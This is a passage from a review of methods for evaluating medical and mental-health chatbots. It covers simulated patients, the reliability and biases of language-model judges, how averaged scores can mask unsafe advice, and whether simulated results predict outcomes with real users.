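In *PATIENT-Ψ* (2024), language models ranked two simulated patients in the opposite order from human experts. Twenty mental health practitioners each held sessions with PATIENT-Ψ, which plays a patient from a detailed psychological profile, and with plain GPT-4, which had only a general description of someone with depression or anxiety. They found PATIENT-Ψ clearly more realistic. One complained that talking to plain GPT-4 was "almost like doing therapy with a therapist". But when GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B rated the conversations for fidelity, both scored plain GPT-4 higher.

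A bias toward output from the judge's own model family can't easily explain this result, because GPT-4 played both patients and Llama 3 made the same mistake. It seems more likely that both models treated a fluent, open account of symptoms as a realistic one. Some of the gap may also exist because the practitioners had used both systems and could see that PATIENT-Ψ offered more features. The same GPT-4 judge did well on a task with a checkable answer. Given five descriptions of a patient's situation, it picked the one the conversation was based on 97% of the time.

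A stronger judge did not remove the problem. In *PatientAct*, Sabour, Ng and colleagues (2026) had people with a background in psychology rate 80 conversations with simulated therapy clients, and had GPT-5.4 rate the same kind of conversations on the same five qualities. Its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.09 to 0.37. The team also tested a simpler version of the simulator, without the step that chooses the client's emotional reaction and behavior before each reply. The human raters scored this version lower on all five qualities, while GPT-5.4 scored it higher on all of them. A developer who relied on the judge would have dropped the step that made the client more realistic. GPT-5.4 did agree with the human raters that the full system was more realistic than three older simulators.

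The third study, PSI-Bench, cites the PATIENT-Ψ result but doesn't retest it. Its own evidence is more favorable to language models. Hoang and colleagues used a model to label each patient message as positive, negative or neutral, and to mark whether the patient was stuck on a problem or moving past it. Given explicit definitions of each label, the model agreed with the majority judgment of mental health professionals, with kappas of 0.73 and 0.70.

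The evidence for the reversal therefore comes from two studies of simulated therapy patients, and the reversal may not apply to scores for clinical models. But in both studies the judge had to give a general impression of human behavior, and rating a clinical model's empathy requires a similar impression.

### Known biases

An influential 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time about which chatbot answer was better. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) reports that the study also documented three biases: toward longer answers, toward an answer because of its position in the pair, and toward the judge's own answers. Position bias matters little when a judge scores one transcript at a time, but the other two biases could affect any of the frameworks.

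Not all language model judges prefer longer answers. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* also describes a 2025 study that found no evidence of this preference in a judge with criteria written for each question. MedPI's judge gave the OpenAI models low marks for conciseness, so it could penalize length when a dimension called for it, but it may still have rewarded long answers on other dimensions. Someone could use the published transcripts to check whether longer conversations score better when the content is similar.

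Gemini models did the scoring in MedPI, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not rank first, so any bias toward Gemini models was too weak to put it there. Such bias could still have raised Gemini's scores by a few points, and detecting that would require a second judge from another developer.

### Do the remedies work?

Researchers usually guard against self-preference by choosing a judge from a different model family than the model it scores. Sabour and colleagues did this in PatientHub, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge simulators that mostly ran on GPT-4o. Hisada and colleagues also added a second judge from another developer, and the two judges gave the same verdict on 86% of criteria. These precautions reduce self-preference but can't correct a bias that all the judges share, as Llama 3's mistake with PATIENT-Ψ suggests.

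Panels of judges have a similar limit, because voting can correct mistakes that differ between judges but not mistakes they share. In the study of replies to users with psychosis, a majority vote of three models agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.74, while the best single model reached 0.75. A panel still protects against choosing a poor judge, since the weakest of the three reached only 0.56 alone. In *DischargeBench*, adding GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-flash to the original judge didn't improve agreement with physicians, and the team went back to one judge. SycoEval-EM's panel of three missed every case of avoidance.

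Letting the judge reason for longer doesn't reliably help either. In the Japanese comparison, Qwen3.8-27B agreed with the physicians slightly better with reasoning off than on, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did about the same either way. This is a reason to test whether MedPI's committee discussion improves the scores. Running a judge several times does at least show how consistent it is. When Qwen3.8-27B scored identical material three times, any two runs gave the same verdict on 92% to 94% of items.

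The best-supported remedy is to replace broad ratings with narrow questions. A judge could record whether the clinical model asked the bus driver about bleeding, over-the-counter drugs and the color of his stools, instead of rating its history-taking from 1 to 4. The case writer would have to list these questions in advance, and the judge couldn't give credit for a good question that nobody anticipated. Empathy is harder to break down. A judge can check whether the clinical model acknowledged that a patient was frightened, but it can't tell very well whether the patient would have felt heard.

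Physicians need to score a sample of the same transcripts on whatever remains a matter of judgement. At least two should rate each transcript independently, to provide a standard for comparing the judge's scores, and the sample should include enough bad conversations to show whether the judge catches them. The workload is manageable. Hisada and colleagues planned 15 minutes per reviewer for each conversation, including time to correct the rubric, so two physicians could cover 80 conversations in about 40 hours in total. MedPI's longer rubric would take more time, but Fajardo and colleagues designed the framework so that experts can score a sample and the team can adjust the judge to match.

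## Can a high overall score hide dangerous advice?

Yes, because an average lets good marks on some dimensions make up for a bad mark on another. Suppose a rubric has five dimensions scored from 1 to 4, and one of them is safety. Model A gets 4 for everything except safety, where it gets 1. Model B gets 3 throughout. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1 with MedPI's formula, their scores are:

- Model A: the average mark is (4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 1) ÷ 5 = 3.4, and (3.4 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.80.
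- Model B: the average mark is 3, and (3 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.67.

The dangerous model, Model A, scores clearly higher. Giving safety extra weight changes this only if the weight is large. If safety has weight w and the other four dimensions share the rest, Model A scores 1 − w and Model B scores 0.67, so Model A stays ahead until safety counts for more than a third of the total. A longer rubric makes the problem worse. In a MedPI conversation with 55 scores, a single 1 among fifty-four 4s would still give an overall score of 98%.

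Averaging over conversations can hide failures even when safety has its own score. A model that gets 4 for safety in 95 conversations and 1 in the other five averages 95%. A model that gets 4 in 85 conversations and 3 in the other 15 also averages 95%, although it never did anything dangerous. MedPI's safety percentages are averages of this kind.

This happens with real scores too. *IatroBench* (2026) rates the harm from what a model leaves out, from 0 for none to 4 for the worst. On nine scenarios about harm reduction (advice that makes a risky practice less dangerous), GPT-5.2 had a better average than Llama 4, 1.8 compared with 2.2. But GPT-5.2 scored 4.0 on one of the nine, which its average hides, while Llama 4 never scored above 3.0. The 4.0 may be partly bad luck, since some of these scores come from a single response.

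### Floors, automatic failures and separate counts

One remedy is to require a minimum score on each dimension. If the minimum is 2, Model A fails and Model B passes. The minimum has to apply to each conversation, because the model with five dangerous conversations in a hundred still averages 3.85 on safety, which would meet almost any minimum.

Floors are sensitive to mistakes by the judge. Suppose each of 55 dimensions had a floor, and a judge model wrongly gave a failing mark 1% of the time on each dimension. If its mistakes were independent, about 42% of flawless conversations would fail at least one dimension. It makes more sense to set floors only for the few dimensions where a low mark means danger.

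A second remedy is to automatically fail any conversation that contains a named error. For the bus driver, one such error might be not sending him for same-day care. This suits judge models, which are better at narrow factual questions than at broad ratings. However, it catches only the errors that someone thought to name. If the list covered missed bleeding but not dosing, a model that told him to double his apixaban would still pass.

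The third option is to leave the average alone and report the harmful conversations separately, so readers can decide how many are too many. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which uses a panel of models to rate harm, cites an earlier study that separately reported unsafe answers to 222 patient questions. In that study, 5% to 13% of answers were unsafe, depending on the model.

Evaluations that count missed emergencies should also count false alarms, because a model that sends everyone to hospital never misses an emergency. In Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, a company benchmark, GPT-5.2 missed only 2% of serious cases but escalated 40% of benign ones. The six highest-scoring models, which include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, missed a similar share of serious cases (1.9% to 2.5%) but escalated only 27% to 29% of benign ones.

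Cortico combines the two errors into one penalty, giving 7 points for completely missing a serious case and 1 for escalating a benign one. It weights serious and benign cases equally. If a model misses 2% of serious cases and escalates 28% of benign ones, the misses add 0.5 × 7 × 0.02 = 0.07 to the penalty and the false alarms add 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14. Even at seven to one, most of the penalty comes from false alarms. This weighting may be reasonable, but readers can't see it from the total alone.

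### NOHARM counts harm on written cases

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues introduced NOHARM, the largest effort to measure harm directly, in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) and thoroughly revised it in 2026. It scores advice on 100 written cases rather than conversations. The cases are based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, so a doctor has already taken the patient's history.

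The team listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take in each case, 4,249 in total. Three physicians rated every action on a scale from 1 (taking it could cause severe harm) to 9 (omitting it could cause severe harm). The team counted an error as potentially severe only if all three physicians had rated it so. A judge model then matched each clinical model's plan to the list. Its agreement with physicians (a kappa of 0.80) was about the same as their agreement with one another (0.78).

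One printed case shows what a harmful recommendation can look like. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 canceled the next dose and referred her to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead with the dose, adding preventive medicines, a slower infusion and close monitoring. A rater who scored only clarity and respect for the patient's wishes could easily have preferred Gemini's plan.

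The main comparison covered 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The clinical tools had the lowest rates, and AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's own tool, LiSA, had the 2.9% rate. In NOHARM's first version, the best models made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases and the worst made more than 40, according to PPC Land. These figures count errors, not affected cases, so they aren't comparable with the newer percentages.

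Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in severe harm among the four clinical tools, but companies have drawn stronger conclusions from the ranking than it can support. AMBOSS announced that it had come first. Fortune (2026) reported that Doximity's tool had come first, and that the head of OpenEvidence, a competitor, objected to "re-tests".

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the plan left out something the patient needed. Readers can easily miss an omission because an incomplete plan can look as competent as a complete one. Some of the omissions may be less serious than they sound. The judge model often marked an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it, and many of the omitted actions were counseling or follow-up, which a doctor reading the plan might have added anyway.

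The team also scored an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, so refusing to help is not automatically safe. This result also affects how to interpret the other percentages. An adviser that does nothing makes every possible omission, so only 37 of the 100 cases contained anything whose omission all three physicians considered severe. If about four-fifths of the worst model's severe errors were omissions, it left out something vital in roughly half of those 37 cases, which is worse than its overall figure of 24.6% suggests.

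NOHARM also has an overall score, an F1 score that gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case calls for eight actions, and omitting one would be a severe error, omitting either of two others a moderate error, and omitting any of the other five a mild error. The total weight is 45. A plan that omits only the action with the highest weight gets credit for 21 ÷ 45, or 47%, while a plan that omits all five with the lowest weight gets 89%. This weighting is much better than counting every action equally, but good advice elsewhere can still offset a severe error in the score. The team chose these weights because nearby weights ranked the models in much the same order, not because of evidence that severe harm is 24 times as bad as mild harm.

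Even when a model's plan is complete, a physician using it may not pass all of it on to the patient. Wu and colleagues had 101 physicians write plans for the same cases, some with help from GPT-5.4. The physicians who had help wrote better plans, but they often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made.

### A symptom guide that was 84% accurate and failed

Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026) show how separate limits work in practice when the test is a conversation. Their study, *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, tested the Personal Health Assistant, a product for patients made by their employer, Verily. The version they tested ran on GPT-5.4-mini. It received basic medical history, such as chronic conditions and recent diagnoses, and then interviewed a simulated patient who disclosed facts only when asked.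 The history would have included the bus driver's irregular heartbeat but not his medicines, so the assistant would have had to ask about them.

Up to five physicians per case independently chose the right level of care, without seeing the assistant's answer. The most common choice became the standard, and ties usually went to the more urgent option. For the 770 cases with a usable standard, the assistant gave this advice:

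| Physicians' choice | Seek care immediately | Arrange a nonurgent visit | Care for yourself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent (406 cases) | 378 | 27 | 1 |
| Nonurgent (305 cases) | 17 | 232 | 56 |
| Self-care (59 cases) | 0 | 23 | 36 |

The assistant was right in 646 of the 770 cases, or 84%. It advised too little care in 84 cases (11%) and too much in 40 (5%).

The team hadn't set a target for overall accuracy. Before the analysis, it had set a limit for each kind of error, and it required the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, not just the observed rate, to fall below the limit:

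| Error | Observed rate | 95% interval | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little care for an urgent case | 6.9% | 4.6–9.8% | 5% | Failed |
| Too little care for a nonurgent case | 18.4% | 14.2–23.2% | 15% | Failed |
| Too much care | 11.0% | 8.0–14.7% | 30% | Passed |

Using the upper end of the interval makes the test strict. To pass, the assistant could miss at most 11 of the 406 urgent cases (2.7%), and it missed 28. Developers also benefit from running a bigger test, since more cases narrow the interval.

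The assistant scored very well on other measures in the same study. When it didn't recommend immediate care, it also told patients when to seek help if they got worse, and the physicians judged this advice appropriate in 94% of their ratings. In all but one of those 377 cases, most of the physicians found at least one suitable diagnosis on its list. Averaging these scores with the level-of-care results could have raised a failing score to a passing one.

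Most of the misses were in cases that divided the physicians. The assistant missed 3 of the 312 cases that all of them judged urgent and 25 of the other 94. This is partly reassuring, because a reasonable doctor might have given some of those 25 patients the same advice. But people often consult a symptom guide because their symptoms are ambiguous. The cases were synthetic and about half were urgent by design, so these rates don't predict how often the assistant would fail in ordinary use. Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that the assistant needed further work and then a study with real users.

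### VERA-MH and the risk of suicide

A failure rule clearly suits conversations about suicide, since warmth can't make up for missing that someone is in danger. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots on simulated users with different levels of suicide risk. It has five dimensions: whether the chatbot notices signs of risk, asks about them directly, guides the person to human help, is supportive, and respects the limits of an AI. The possible ratings are best practice, suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, high potential for harm, and not relevant.

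The judge model answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, starting with the most serious failures in each dimension. A single serious failure gives that dimension the "high potential for harm" rating, however good the rest of the conversation was. The result is a grid of 20 numbers showing the share of conversations at each rating for each dimension. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that this makes chatbots harder to compare, but they didn't want to lose detail by combining the results into a single score.

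A single score could hide large differences between the skills being tested. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, used an earlier version of the test on 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The judge found high potential for harm in half of the conversations when rating whether the chatbot asked directly about risk, but in only three when rating whether it respected the limits of an AI. Spring Health, which employs most of the VERA-MH team, has still condensed the results for its own product into one number. Mathew, in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI*, reports a score of 82 out of 100, up from 76. The product could have lost the other 18 points for stiff wording or for failing to mention a crisis line.

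In the same 90 conversations, the judge, GPT-4o, agreed with clinicians fairly well. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and their agreement with one another was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works with more than two raters. The judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. When the team added the judge as a fourth rater, overall agreement was 0.76, so it was about as consistent with the clinicians as another clinician would be.

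The judge models agreed less with the clinicians on the worst ratings, where agreement matters most here. The four models that the team tried caught 77% to 85% of the cases that the clinicians' consensus had rated "high potential for harm". A chatbot could therefore appear noticeably safer to a judge model than to the clinicians.

The simulated users weren't always as difficult as intended either. Their instructions specified how openly to disclose suicidal thoughts, but clinicians' ratings matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. Bentley and colleagues point out that risk is hardest to recognize in people who disclose little, so the test needs to include them reliably. The current version of the test has 100 user profiles, compared with 10 in this study.

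### How many clean conversations are enough?

Suppose a model has no dangerous failures in a test. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a short test can easily miss a rare event. If the model fails with probability p in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

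(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 100 clean conversations, the failure rate could still plausibly be 3%. A bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean conversations, and if even one of them fails, the number needed rises to about 4,700. (The two-sided interval in the Verily study is a little stricter and gives about 3.7 ÷ n when there are no failures.)

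Belli and colleagues recommend 200 conversations per chatbot, two for each profile. That is enough to reveal common failures, but a chatbot that passed all 200 could still have a failure rate as high as about 1.5%. OpenAI has reported that roughly 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. If each person had one such conversation, a failure rate of 1.5% would affect 18,000 people a week, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would affect 1,200.

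Running more conversations isn't especially expensive. Belli and colleagues estimate that evaluating one chatbot costs about $220, and at the same rate 3,000 conversations would cost roughly $3,300. Making them count as 3,000 independent trials is harder. NOHARM, for example, has 1,100 items but only 100 underlying cases, each with ten variants that change irrelevant details. Results for versions of the same case correlate at 0.5 to 0.85. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, the 1,100 items provide only about as much information as 115 to 185 independent ones. If a model made no severe errors on any of them, the upper bound on its severe-error rate would be roughly 1.6% to 2.6%, rather than the 0.3% obtained from 3 ÷ 1,100. Repeating the same few simulated patients thousands of times has the same weakness.

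The bound is higher if the judge misses some dangerous conversations. If the judge catches a share s of them, a test of n conversations with no detected failures gives a bound of about 3 ÷ (s × n). At 77%, the lowest share for the VERA-MH judges, a bound of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,900 conversations. Developers can also weaken the result by fixing the failures they find and retesting on the same patient profiles, because the model may then do better on those profiles than on others.

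The same arithmetic applies to real patients. If the supervising doctor in a clinic trial never has to stop a conversation for safety, the true failure rate may still be above zero, and the fewer patients in the trial, the higher it could be.

Even 3,000 independent, correctly judged conversations cover only the kinds of patient in the test, in the proportions the test used. If 60 of the conversations are with patients who blame a dangerous symptom on something harmless, as the bus driver might blame his black stools on liquorice, the bound for such patients is 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. A test with no such patients sets no bound for them.

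## Do scores with simulated patients predict results with members of the public?

The evidence so far suggests that scores with simulated patients only loosely predict results with members of the public. In the most direct medical test, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), members of the public and simulated users took the same ten cases to the same three chatbots. The simulated users got more answers right, and their scores were at best a rough guide to which cases people would get wrong. *Nature Medicine* published the study in February 2026, but the models it tested date from 2024, and its design limits what it can show about rubric scores.

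### The Oxford trial

Between August and October 2024, Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults online and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups consulted a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, and the team collected 600 responses per group.

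The causes in the scenarios ranged from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. In the brain-bleed scenario, the participant played a student who suddenly got a very severe headache at the cinema. Every scenario also included irrelevant details, so participants had to decide what to pass on.

Participants then chose one of five dispositions and listed the medical conditions they considered relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the best disposition for each scenario. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, had listed conditions that could explain the symptoms, and a participant's list counted as correct if it included at least one of these. The team also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions.

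| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User lists a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

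On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on their own and about 69% of the time in conversation, but at most about a third of users listed one.

The control group was better than the chatbot users at naming a relevant condition. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times theirs, so its rate was probably between 40% and 50%. The four groups did about equally well on disposition, with 43% of all responses correct, and all four tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

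### Where the answers got lost

Some users told the chatbot too little. The team read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Several users mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's replies could be. One user seems to have deliberately withheld facts to test the chatbot.

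The models made mistakes too. Two replies each focused on a single incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In another conversation, the model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and then the Australian emergency line.

Two participants with the brain-bleed scenario sent similar messages and got opposite advice. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints one of the messages, which mentions a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room. The other participant got the correct advice to seek emergency care. The printed message doesn't mention that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign of a bleed. The participant may not have known this mattered, and GPT-4o offered an explanation without first asking how the headache began.

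The larger loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. In at least 34 of every 100 conversations, the model named one but the user didn't list any relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they would have done almost as well by picking at random from the model's suggestions.

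Part of this loss may come from the scoring. A model that suggests several conditions has more chances to be right than a person who lists one, and someone can follow good advice to go to hospital without remembering the name of the disease.

Even so, the loss is a problem for any framework that scores only the transcript. A relevant condition came up most often in conversations with Command R+, so a judge model that gave credit for naming one would have ranked Command R+ first. But its users listed the fewest relevant conditions, an estimated 0.34 to 0.43 per response, compared with 0.42 to 0.54 for GPT-4o's users. These differences could be due to chance.

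### What exam scores and simulated users predicted

Bean and colleagues first checked whether exam scores would have predicted the human results. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions as their scenarios. The models' scores on these questions were higher than their users' scores on the scenarios in all 30 comparisons for conditions and in 26 of 30 for dispositions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the human results, though some exam scores were very rough because only six questions were about tinnitus and ten about the brain bleed.

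The team then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, using a prompt adapted from CRAFT-MD. The simulated user received the scenario and the two questions, and talked to the chatbot until it was ready to answer them. The team ran each combination of model and scenario ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

| | Models alone | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
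| Right disposition | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

Simulated users did about as well on disposition as the models did alone, so testing with them would not have shown the loss that occurred with people. On conditions, simulated users did worse than the models alone, but the loss was only a little over half as large as with people.

The simulated users also varied much less than people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated users were either all right or all wrong about the disposition, so the nine runs after the first added almost no information.

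To test whether people struggled with the same scenarios as the simulated users, Bean and colleagues fitted a straight line across the ten scenarios for each model:

human accuracy = a + b × simulated accuracy

These were the slopes, b, with their margins of error:

| Users of | Disposition | Relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
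| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

With a slope of 0.33, when simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only about 3 points higher, compared with about 10 if the slope were 1. If we combine that slope with the overall averages, people would choose the right disposition about 57% of the time in a scenario that simulated users always got right, and about 24% of the time in one they always got wrong.

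But the slope can be shallow even when the correlation is strong. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the spread of the human scores and divided by the spread of the simulated ones. Most simulated scores were 0% or 100%, which is as spread out as scores can be, so the line would be fairly flat even if people and simulated patients found exactly the same scenarios hard. If the margins are ordinary 95% intervals, the disposition slopes imply correlations of about 0.7 for GPT-4o, 0.6 for Llama 3 and 0.4 for Command R+.

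Ten scenarios are too few to estimate these correlations well. Still, the simulated users' scores were probably a better guide to which scenarios people would misjudge than Bean and colleagues suggest by calling them "only weakly predictive". The scores did not provide a usable estimate of how often people would be right. For conditions, the slopes show no sign of a useful relationship.

The regressions also compare scenarios, but someone choosing a chatbot needs to compare models. The trial included only three models, and their users did about equally well on disposition, so it can't show whether simulated patients would rank models correctly.

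### How far does the result apply?

All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because newer models will probably do better on medical benchmarks, but the researchers don't know whether people will benefit. A newer model could reduce the first loss by asking better questions, but the second might persist because it depends on what people do with a correct suggestion.

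The simulator was also basic, with a prompt that gave the patient no persona and no instruction to withhold information. A more reticent patient might have lowered the scores, bringing them closer to those with real people, but lower scores wouldn't necessarily be better predictions. In customer service, more realistic instructions made one simulator less like people overall.

The participants were paid £2.25 each to act as patients. They may have taken less care than someone with a real headache, and they could only report what the scenario said, whereas a real patient can notice whether it hurts to bend their neck. On the other hand, they weren't frightened or in pain. Incomplete messages also occur outside role-play. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots, describes users who unintentionally leave out context and ask leading questions.

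The trial measured whether users reached the right answer, not how well the chatbot communicated, so it doesn't test whether rubric scores for clarity or empathy predict users' answers. The published conversations make such a test possible. For *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters scored some of the longest conversations, from two of the scenarios, on qualities such as sensitivity and structure. They didn't know how the participants had done, so researchers could compare the ratings with the participants' answers. However, the raters sometimes disagreed on basics, such as whether a model's failure to reply was a technical fault or a sign of hostility.

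### Newer models and real users

In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 Fitbit users in the US described their own symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash between June 2025 and April 2026. One version left the user in charge of the conversation, as consumer chatbots usually do. The other four asked follow-up questions, and each gave significantly more accurate diagnoses than the first. The two that followed a standard medical history included the right diagnosis among their top five 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the two that chose their own questions.

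So better interviewing seems to reduce the first loss with real users. Most of the fall in the Oxford trial came after the model had named a relevant condition, although Breda and colleagues attribute the fall largely to the incomplete information that laypeople gave. Their own study can't show whether better interviewing would reduce this later loss, because it scored the model's list and not the user's conclusion. Its accuracy figures also cover only the fewer than one in ten people who reported a diagnosis from a clinician.

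*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned US adults to prepare for a medical appointment with either a plain chatbot or one that followed a structured plan. Both chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The analysis covered the 802 people who went on to have an eligible health conversation with their chatbot. Clinicians read a sample of the conversations and rated the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of those with the structured chatbot and 50.6% of those with the plain one. Users also judged the result themselves, and 73.8% of those with the structured chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those with the plain one.

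Clinicians and users favored the same version, by similar margins. But their ratings of individual conversations weren't significantly correlated, so a conversation that a clinician rated highly didn't reliably leave the user feeling better prepared. The team tested for correlations stronger than 0.30, so there may still be a weaker one. Users also reported only how prepared they felt, which may differ from how prepared they were.

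Newer models may not always be safer in ordinary use. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. In all four countries, the share of high-risk responses rose with each model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and it fell with GPT-5.2 only in India and Nigeria. These results suggest that rising exam scores are a poor guide to risk in use, but they don't show that the models themselves got worse, because people may have brought more serious questions to the newer ones.

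More trials like Oxford's are coming. One, described in a registry entry that Syfrah reproduces, assigns laypeople to DeepSeek or a search engine and compares them with the model alone and with doctors.

Neither Breda's trial nor Tan's was designed to test simulated patients, so they don't show whether simulated patients predict results any better with newer models. The closest recent comparison used psychiatrists in place of the public. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on conversations with simulated psychiatric patients. They then tested the original and trained versions on 60 scenarios, with psychiatrists playing the patients and again with simulated patients.

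The simulation correctly predicted that the trained version would do better with the psychiatrists, but it overstated the gain. Scored by the same judge model on a scale from 0 to 1, the improvement was 0.21 with the psychiatrists and 0.34 with the simulated patients. Some of the difference may be because the model had trained on the same simulator.

The simulation was almost no help in predicting which scenarios would show the most improvement. The team calculated the gain for each scenario in each setting and correlated the results:

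| What changes | Correlation between gains |
|---|---|
| Judge model replaces psychiatrists as rater, same conversations | 0.40 |
| Simulated patients replace psychiatrists as patients, same judge | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.09 |

Replacing the patient seems to have lowered the correlations more than replacing the rater did. However, each version had only one conversation per scenario with a psychiatrist, so chance differences would have lowered the correlations even with an excellent simulator. Psychiatrists also know which facts matter, so results with untrained members of the public might be even harder to predict.

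### Simulators trained on human conversations

Developers can train the simulator on what real people typed instead of instructing a general-purpose model to act like a patient. The best evidence that this improves prediction comes from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025). The researchers had people answer 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement with help from GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained a GPT-4o simulator on the conversations for 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

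The table shows how well each method's accuracy on a question correlated with the accuracy of people using the same chatbot:

| Method | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers the question alone | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, instructions only | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user, trained on human conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The untrained simulator predicted human results less accurately than giving the chatbot the question directly. It rarely reproduced people's mistakes and greatly overestimated how well they would do. Training improved its predictions a lot, but for Llama they were only slightly better than those made without a simulator. Tests of simulated patients should therefore also check whether they predict human results better than the model's score without a simulated patient.

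ChatBench also shows that conversation can shrink the difference between models. GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama when the models were tested alone, but only 5 to 9 points higher when people used them. A hospital choosing between an expensive model and a cheap one would want to know whether a reported gap came from testing the models alone or with people.

Three other papers, not specifically about medicine, also favor training simulators on human data. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that models trained to act as users behave more like people than assistants instructed to play users do. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), trained simulators' ratings of 909 tutoring and writing conversations matched the real users' ratings better than untrained simulators' ratings did. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM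 Assistants* (2026) proposes judging a simulator by how well people do with assistants trained on it, and argues for basing simulators on real human behavior.

The same method could work for patients. Bean and colleagues have published their conversations, and Breda and colleagues are releasing theirs to qualified researchers. But Bean and colleagues' conversations cover only ten scenarios, so a simulator trained on them could learn little beyond how people describe those ten problems. Researchers would have to show that it works on new scenarios and with new clinical models.

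### How to measure predictive validity

A proper study would fix the simulated patients, the rubric and the judge model in advance. It would then score many clinical models in simulation, randomly assign members of the public to use those models on the same cases, and compare each model's score with the decisions its users make.

The number of models matters most. If the study included 20 models and found a correlation of 0.7 between simulated scores and human results, the 95% interval would run from about 0.37 to 0.87. With 12 models it would run from 0.21 to 0.91, and with three, as in Oxford, the usual formula gives no interval. The models should include weak ones and several close competitors. The researchers should report the ranking among the close competitors separately, because the overall correlation can be high just because simulated scores separate the terrible models from the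 rest.

A study of 20 models is feasible. With 600 responses per model, as in Oxford, it would need 12,000 responses from about 6,000 people, fewer than half the number in Breda's study. At Oxford's rate, payments to participants would come to £13,500, though staff and recruitment would cost more. Each model's score with human participants would have a margin of error of about 4 points. The study would also need far more than ten scenarios, or it would mostly measure how the models handle those ten.

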